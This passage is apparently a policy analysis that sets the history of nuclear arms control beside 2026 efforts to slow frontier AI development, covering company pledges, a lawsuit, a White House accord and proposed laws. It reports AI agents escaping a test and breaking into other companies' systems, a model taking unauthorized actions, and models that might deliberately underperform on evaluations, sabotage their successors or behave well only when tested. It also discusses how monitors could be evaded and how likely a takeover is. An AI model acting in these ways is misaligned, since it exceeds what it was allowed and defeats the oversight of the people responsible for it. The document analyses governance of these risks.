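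Oppenheimer, Fermi and two other physicists gave the government different advice five days later. In the Scientific Panel's *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Their advice didn't address the Franck Report's main argument, which was about the arms race after the war, and they said they had no special competence in political questions. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

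### Three plans for control

Most serious work on international control began only after Hiroshima. In March 1946, a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to catch governments misusing their own plants. They proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants among countries so that no country would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

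President Truman had appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch changed the plan before presenting it on 14 June, when he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Set up the Authority, then share information and hand over plants in stages | Survey Soviet resources | Ban the bomb by treaty |
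| American bombs | Give them up at the end | Give them up at the end | Destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Supervision | The Authority owns mines and dangerous plants | The Authority owns dangerous plants and inspects or licenses the rest | A committee under the Security Council |
| Violations | Rely on openness and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each state punishes under its own law, and the veto remains |

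The American Baruch Plan and the Soviet Gromyko Plan each required the other country to take the riskiest step first. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and laboratories while the United States kept its bombs and continued making more. If the United States then withdrew, it would have lost little and learned a great deal. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both at once. The Gromyko Plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

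Baruch's main demand was that no country be able to veto punishment for breaking the treaty, although the veto hardly mattered. Wallace and others pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the rest would be free to respond as they wished, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules said.

The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse the American plan. Inspectors would bring foreigners into a closed society and might locate its atomic plants for an American attack. It also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority. Above all, Stalin wanted his own bomb and had fully committed to building one after August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained,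 which everyone understood as a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. A fairer order of steps would have removed one Soviet objection, but not Stalin's wish for a bomb or his fear of inspection. They also describe a dilemma that does not depend on Stalin, which is that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack.

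### Four years alone

Some prominent people thought the United States should force the Soviet Union to agree while it had the only bombs. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known for his pacifism, called for the United States to threaten war.

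But the American arsenal was tiny, with about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and thirteen at the end of 1947. Its size was so secret that, in January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 bombs. They also didn't know where many of the Soviet atomic plants were. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army could occupy much of Europe for at least a year. The American public wanted its soldiers home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack would betray American principles.

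Overconfidence also reduced the pressure to act. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually predicted the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed the Soviets lacked good uranium and the United States could buy up the world's supply, but he kept the buying secret, so few people could challenge his reasoning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

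The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most of American intelligence. Bush, Conant and the Franck group had been about right about the timing. The monopoly had given the United States no decisive strategic advantage, and Byrnes had found in 1945 that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets.

The United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. The world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by the end of 1964.

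Controls on nuclear weapons came later and gradually. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority Oppenheimer had wanted, as the June 2026 post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* points out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aimed to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In 1972 the two superpowers signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement and a treaty limiting missile defences, and in 1991 they signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI cites SALT as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate, but concedes that the agreements did not fully succeed in reducing existing arsenals. These measures limited the damage, but the first limits on the superpowers' missiles came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and they were possible only because nobody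 had started a nuclear war in the meantime.

### What changed at the threshold

Before August 1945, the most valuable secret was that a bomb was possible. A government deciding whether to build one had to risk a fortune without knowing whether any amount would be enough. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that it could be done, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately. Six days after the bombing, the American government published a long technical account of the project, partly to set limits on what scientists could discuss. The remaining secrets concerned engineering, and Soviet spies already had many of them.

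Hiroshima also made public debate possible. During the war Roosevelt had confined nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Bush had told the scientists not to discuss it. Afterwards scientists organised, lobbied Congress and explained the bomb to newspapers, and within a year the United States had formally offered to give up its monopoly. But publicity did not always help the case for control. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 reduced support further.

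Stopping also meant giving up more after 1945. In 1944 the United States would have had to close a project, but in 1946 it would have had to surrender a weapon that its planners wanted for the defence of Europe. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon its own project after seeing what the weapon could do. The United States could now bargain with its bombs, but having them also gave it a reason to prefer no agreement to one that involved real concessions. Baruch's team, for example, was content to let the talks fail because it expected the American lead to last for decades.

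The history therefore supports the Prague participants' belief that prevention is easier before the first system exists. However, when the bomb project would have been easiest to stop, hardly anyone was allowed to know about it. An earlier offer might have failed too, since Stalin's spies had told him about the bomb long before Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single case, and that a different leader or war might have changed the outcome.

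### How well the comparison fits AI

The first atomic bombs were hard to produce in quantity. After Nagasaki, the United States could produce a plutonium bomb about every ten days, and a spy who stole the design still needed reactors and uranium. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. The holder of a general AI system might therefore not face the shortage that restrained the United States in 1946, but theft could also end its monopoly faster. Ord expects key ideas to leak within about two months to two years, even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, so he argues that developers can't leave safety research until just before they reach general AI.

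Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, so a ban on atomic bombs in 1946 would have disrupted very little business. Private companies lead in AI and already sell it throughout the economy. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear facilities are easier to monitor than AI development, and that a country gains little from more bombs once it can survive an attack and strike back. They see no such plateau for AI. Negotiators failed even though these differences make the bomb look easier to control than AI.

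The threshold was also unusually clear. Pictures of Hiroshima left no doubt that the bomb existed, whereas people already disagree about whether general AI does. An unclear threshold might leave more time to negotiate, because no single moment would start the race. But it could also mean that no event shocks governments into considering radical plans, as Hiroshima did.

Finally, a bomb does not choose targets or resist being switched off. The nearest nuclear equivalent to misalignment was the risk that a test would go wrong by itself. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that it could not, but wartime secrecy prevented any outside review. Ord compares this with a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, when American scientists misjudged one ingredient and the explosion was three times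 as large as they had predicted, even though they had spent longer on that calculation and knew more about the physics.

### Noticing that AGI is within reach

In 1932 no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. By 1942 the remaining problems were clear enough to divide among thousands of people. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how to tell when AI research has made the same transition. They call the period after it a "runway", during which a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project could reach AGI within a few years. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, and the same share of GDP in 2020 was roughly $80 billion a year.

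They suggest looking for several signs:

- Researchers can list the separate problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of computing power or data will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- Teams can try several approaches at once and learn quickly which ones work.
- Well-informed organisations change their behaviour, for example when a laboratory suddenly raises far more money or a government turns secretive about research.

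The last sign resembles the missing names in the physics journals. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway probably still lay ahead, partly because no laboratory had secured even several billion dollars a year. That reason no longer holds, since companies now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on AI. Levin and Maas also allowed that there might be no runway, because a single cheap discovery might complete AGI without warning.

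Levin and Maas worry most that governments will change course suddenly. A state may support cooperation for years because AGI seems distant, then decide that a crash programme could succeed and that its rivals must have noticed too. It might start one at once, even if it is unsure, much as the Allies raced a German programme they knew little about. Levin and Maas therefore want shared public measures of how close AGI is, so that governments don't have to guess in private. This could prevent a race based on a false alarm. But if the measures showed that AGI was within reach, every government would learn that a crash programme could succeed, as Stalin did from Hiroshima. Levin and Maas accept that risk because they think leaving governments to guess in secret is more dangerous.

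## The 2026 call by AI companies to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies all came out in favour of slowing down on the same day, though no law required them to. Leo Szilard, by contrast, had to ask physicists one at a time to keep quiet, and his effort failed because of one refusal in Paris. The months after the companies' call are the closest thing so far to a trial of voluntary prevention among people who build frontier models.

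### The employees' letter

In June, Anthropic had already promised to pause, but only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches post critical of the company. Any developer can safely make that promise, because it doesn't have to pause if even one competitor continues.

On 28 July, employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into other companies' systems. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical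 and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

The signatories wanted mechanisms for slowing AI development to be available but did not ask anyone to use them yet, which made the letter easy to sign. The copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 soon afterwards. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the letter as companies, although OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment beside his signature, urging the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government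 got involved.

Some slowing had already begun. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After incidents of its own, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features for a time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", whereas each company had made these changes on its own after something went wrong.

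The lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI also wanted the companies to act together. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in the July break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

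He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models then could not deceive or plan well enough for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong, so the extra time would have been of little use. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes that another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good explanation of why he didn't call for a slowdown earlier, but it also implies that a slowdown is worthwhile only if someone uses the extra time for that work.

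His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside safety assessors lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own rules and can report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
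2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The rest of the plan depends most on the evaluators. In the models of repeated races, a firm holds back only if it can soon find out whether its rival is holding back too. An evaluator who sees training schedules could report this months before a release would reveal it.

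Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". But he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

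Four people had endorsed the same phrase, but at least two of them meant different things by it. Withholding a model from release is a much weaker idea than Amodei's. It protects the public from criminals who might misuse the model, but does nothing about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the company. It also makes rivals' progress harder to see, so each firm has more reason to suspect that the others are moving ahead.

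### The lawsuit

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Their case, Buist v. Anthropic, rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Competitors who agree to make less of something usually harm their customers, who pay more or get less. The plaintiffs argue that an agreement to improve AI more slowly does the same, because subscribers pay for a service that keeps getting better and get less for their money if it improves less.

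If the two pizzerias agreed to go back to forty-minute delivery, they would be in the same position. Their riders would be safer, but a customer could complain that the owners had agreed to stop competing.

The plaintiffs say that rivals are not allowed to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the danger is invented. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to the companies making that decision, and says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

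The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the day after that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

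The companies can answer that praising an essay is not an agreement, and that giving evaluators access does not restrict anyone's output. A real joint slowdown would be harder to defend. The game-theoretic models favour conditional promises, in which each firm slows down because the others do and speeds up again if they cheat. In an antitrust case, those conditions would make separate decisions look like a single agreement. A company that slows down alone faces much less legal risk, but it has the least reason to expect rivals to follow.

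### The White House's answer

Only the US government could remove that obstacle, and it declined. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that whoever wins AI wins. Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety, and the state-run *China Daily* objected that a global safety framework without China was not quite global.

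On 29 September the president brought the companies to Washington to sign something else. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Its signatories promised four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
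- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and several other executives attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, though its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

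None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The text makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is close to what the plaintiffs in Buist say they want but is not a joint slowdown. The text is also weaker than Amodei's first step on evaluators. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. An outside auditor who reviews a company's controls also need not have anything like an employee's access.

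Trump gave his view of pacing at the signing. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). Participants in the 2017 Tokyo workshop had hoped to calm a race by making it acceptable to come second. Trump's message to companies and foreign governments makes every competitor more afraid of losing, which in the 2013 model leads them to give up more safety.

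Still, the accord got six rival companies to agree to outside checks and gave them a reason to meet that the government has publicly endorsed. If a later law limits the pace of AI development, someone will already be responsible for checking compliance.

### What the companies did

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 30 November, the company's head announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and argued for legislation that would bind everyone.

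Anthropic's largest step was to delay pretraining, the long, expensive first stage in which a model gains most of its basic abilities. It moved the start for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities moved to safety, monitoring and security, and more than 100 other employees were moving. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers to make their weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. These details come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

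Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its staff's use of one model during testing, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The 14-day wait before a new frontier model can be used to help build its successors is an experiment, and safety work is exempt.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. But in his September essay he wrote of gaining a year or two, and it would take about nine such delays to gain one year.

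During the 14-day wait, researchers can go on using the previous model to develop the next one, so the company loses only the new model's advantage over the previous one. The wait gives people two weeks to study a new model before it influences its successors. That could be enough to catch an obvious fault, but a subtle one, such as a model behaving well whenever it detects signs of a test, might easily take longer to find.

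Meanwhile, AI companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released its 6.2 models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of which was Gemini 4 Neon. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) juxtaposes this statement with Amodei's request for a speed limit.

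These releases are weak evidence for or against a slowdown, because companies decide to train a model long before they release it. Most of the autumn's releases probably reflect decisions made before September. If a company delayed pretraining in November, the result would be a late or missing model in 2027.

### What critics say

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is the bluntest criticism, and asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training begins. The news was also not entirely new, because Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October for its share sale, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month.

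The best reply also comes from the prospectus. A false statement there carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something. Embedded evaluators could confirm the rest if they had seen the schedule and were free to talk about it, but it is uncertain whether they have enough access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the companies for letting evaluators in but writes that they have not granted the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

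Other critics see a commercial motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it, and strict rules could benefit a company that can afford the lawyers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the proposed rules would let the established laboratories keep new competitors out of the market.

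The share price proves little because, as Tech Trenches concedes, index funds had to buy the stock that same day. There is also some evidence that Anthropic made a real sacrifice. Amodei says the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. A measure can be good for a company's reputation and still make its models safer. The motive matters mostly because it helps predict what the company will do when restraint hurts its business. Its record on that is mixed, since it weakened its safety pledge earlier in the year to keep pace with competitors, according to The Next Web.

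Mowshowitz thinks the measures are too weak even if everyone involved is sincere. Amodei's strategy is what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz accepts this, but argues that a company must also race to superintelligence to lead, which pushes its rivals to do the same. If even the best practices are inadequate, he thinks, getting rivals to copy them doesn't justify pushing them to race.

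Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes safe development is possible or how Anthropic would find out if that belief were wrong. This is the weakest point in Amodei's case. A promise to stop on discovering danger depends on tests that can detect it, and Amodei proposed pacing because the tests were falling behind.

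### How anyone could tell that it had worked

To win damages, the subscribers suing in Buist have to show that models improved more slowly than they would have without an agreement. Supporters of pacing who want to call the slowdown a success have to show the same thing, and also that the extra time made the models safer.

The speed of progress alone cannot show whether a company has slowed down. If AI research is accelerating as Amodei says, a company could slow down a good deal and still improve its models faster than it did in 2025. There is also no agreed way to measure the frontier. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure it, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, invited other companies to do the same, and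 proposed using the figure to measure pacing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower number is better. The statistic is hard to dispute, but it covers only one stage of development. A company could hold it steady while making its models much more capable through later training.

A dated record would help more. If evaluators had seen the original plan, they could publish when training was due to begin, when it did begin, and how much computing power went to other research in between. They could also report whether the company had met safety goals it had written down in advance. Anthropic used such goals in the summer, when its reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to product work, but the November delay lasts until the company is satisfied.

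Rivals' behaviour would be stronger evidence still, because a slowdown at one company mainly changes which company leads. So far, OpenAI has matched the commitment to evaluators, which it did within a day, but not the delay. A few hours after the second essay, Altman and Brockman instead proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to start training or extend its delay. If it starts on schedule, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it finished its safety work or never meant to wait longer. If it extends the delay while Google and OpenAI keep releasing models, the decision will be much harder to explain as publicity.

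## Proposed laws to limit the pace of AI development

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together may be sued. A law could solve both problems. If Congress ordered every American developer to slow down, none would gain by refusing, and customers would have no private agreement to sue over. In one version of the 2013 model, a rule that binds both teams doubles each team's expected payoff from the race. Someone would still have to decide what the law should measure and how to catch companies that break it.

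The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes starting with a temporary pause, then replacing it with limits on either computing power or the use of AI in research, and eventually capping the risk that each company may create. The forecasting group drew up these proposals in less than a week after the employees' open letter and calls them tentative.

### Four ways to slow companies down

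The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, and auditors would then only have to check that the computers were doing nothing else. A company could still stockpile data for training after the pause and keep looking for cheaper ways to run its existing models. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce rules under which training could resume.

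One proposed rule would require each company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check how the company used its computing power. In Gan's model, companies weakened a safety requirement by putting the rest of their computing power into faster research. The customer share would prevent this by leaving them little computing power to redirect.

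A company could cheat by disguising its research as a customer's. It might have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data, or train new models on records of customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid both. Whistleblowers might be enough to enforce these bans if the penalties were harsh, though the group would rather have auditors as well.

Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable. For example, a technique that gets a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product. The group expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety work from product work, so auditors would mainly check that the company had published its research. A company that used its safety share to improve its products would then pay the whole cost of research that its competitors could also use.

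This solution is clever, but a company that has to publish everything may keep its best code out of safety experiments, which would then reveal less about its most advanced models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, allow approved exceptions for secrets such as a model's architecture, and raise the share once the arrangement produced useful safety work. The group still assumes that the published research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power, raising the effective amount from 5% to 10%.

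Regulators would also track how fast models were improving and adjust the shares. This would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. Auditors could train a model further on the tested tasks to reveal hidden ability, and use AI systems to search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

The government could limit which models developers may use for AI research, instead of limiting computing power. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which would permit no more than four rounds of recursive self-improvement in three years. If AI adds little to research, the rule would barely slow research down, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast may find it acceptable. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training, and the public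 would probably get each new model before its developer could use it for research.

To enforce the age limit, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Writing a training program clearly does, but repairing the software that schedules jobs on a company's computers is a less clear case. If the law exempted testing and safety work, companies would be tempted to describe other work that way. The group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse. The age limit also would not stop a company from giving an old model better tools and instructions.

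All these rules slow down careful and careless work alike. The group would ideally cap the risk itself. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a legal limit. It could slow down, but it could also withdraw a model it had caught trying to shape its successor, or choose a safer design that was ten times less efficient. The cap could also leave more of the delay for the later stages of development, when the group thinks extra time is most useful.

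The easiest way around a risk cap is to persuade the assessors to give a low estimate, and companies would press them to do so. The estimates would be judgements that no experiment could confirm. There is also little experience of making such estimates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a risk report based on companies' internal information, but the report doesn't put a number on the risk.

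### What a 1% monthly limit means

The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with figures it calls highly uncertain. At full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap would reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says this means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month with three frontier companies.

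If the risks are independent, each company gets through a month safely with probability 0.99, and all three get through m months with probability 0.99^(3m). A 40% chance of takeover leaves a 60% chance of safety, so

0.99^(3m) = 0.6, which gives m = ln 0.6 / (3 ln 0.99) ≈ 17 months.

This is odd, because the race at full speed takes 18 months. On these figures, companies under a regime designed to slow them down would reach the same risk budget slightly sooner than with no regime. By the same calculation, the full-speed risk is about 2.5% per company per month. Read literally, the regime in the example cuts the monthly risk by more than half without adding any time.

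The group may only have been rounding. It thinks pacing within the United States could gain about a year. If the transition took 30 months, the limit would have to be about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The assumption that the companies' risks are independent matters even more. Companies that use similar methods may fail in similar ways, and if their risks coincided completely, three companies would pose no more risk than one. A monthly risk of 1% would then take 51 months to add up to 40%.

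The group's footnote to the 1% figure discusses when a takeover counts as irreversible but includes no calculations. Assessors would have to settle that definition before they could make any estimate. One possible threshold is the death of more than a billion people, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. Another is the point at which a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, which would give more warning but may be harder to agree on.

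The group concedes that a 1% risk is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, a 1% risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. Yet the group thinks companies might struggle to reduce the risk even to 1%, because they would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than anyone expected.

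### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits should begin once companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for when companies will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, though engineers do more than write code. Some members would impose strict limits today, while others think that would be neutral or only slightly good. They all want a moderate trial now, such as a safety share of 5% to 20%, because a government that waits for the milestone may recognise it too late.

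Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are less sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would have the government define in advance when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and push companies to redirect resources only if that happens. Until then they favour measures that have few drawbacks or bring other benefits, such as better government testing. This approach handles false alarms well, but it depends on someone noticing when AI research has crossed the threshold, so they want companies to disclose more about how much of their research they have automated.

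### Amodei's speed limit

The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles:

1. Companies assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
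3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety work is exempt.
5. Regulators block models that pass set capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Amodei called the wait a "control rod" for the automation of AI research. The comparison is a good one. A 90-day wait changes little if a company needs a year to build each generation of models, but it would still hold the company to about four generations a year if AI could build one in a week. Development already shows signs of accelerating. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was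 improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

The wait has two weak points. It applies only to a "much more capable" model, so a company might avoid it by splitting one large advance into several small ones. The exemption for safety work does not require companies to publish that work, and relies on the distinction that the AI Futures Project thinks regulators would struggle to draw. Embedded evaluators could catch obvious abuse, but they would have to judge many borderline cases.

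Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but he names none, so it is impossible to say how much the fifth principle would slow anyone down. He wants a binding law because voluntary measures leave the public exposed to any one company that refuses to take part.

### Limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. It proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI becomes, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were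 doing.

OpenAI would set the thresholds using other evaluations and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity is also a strange way to measure how far AI exceeds people, since human intelligence is not normally judged by next-word prediction.

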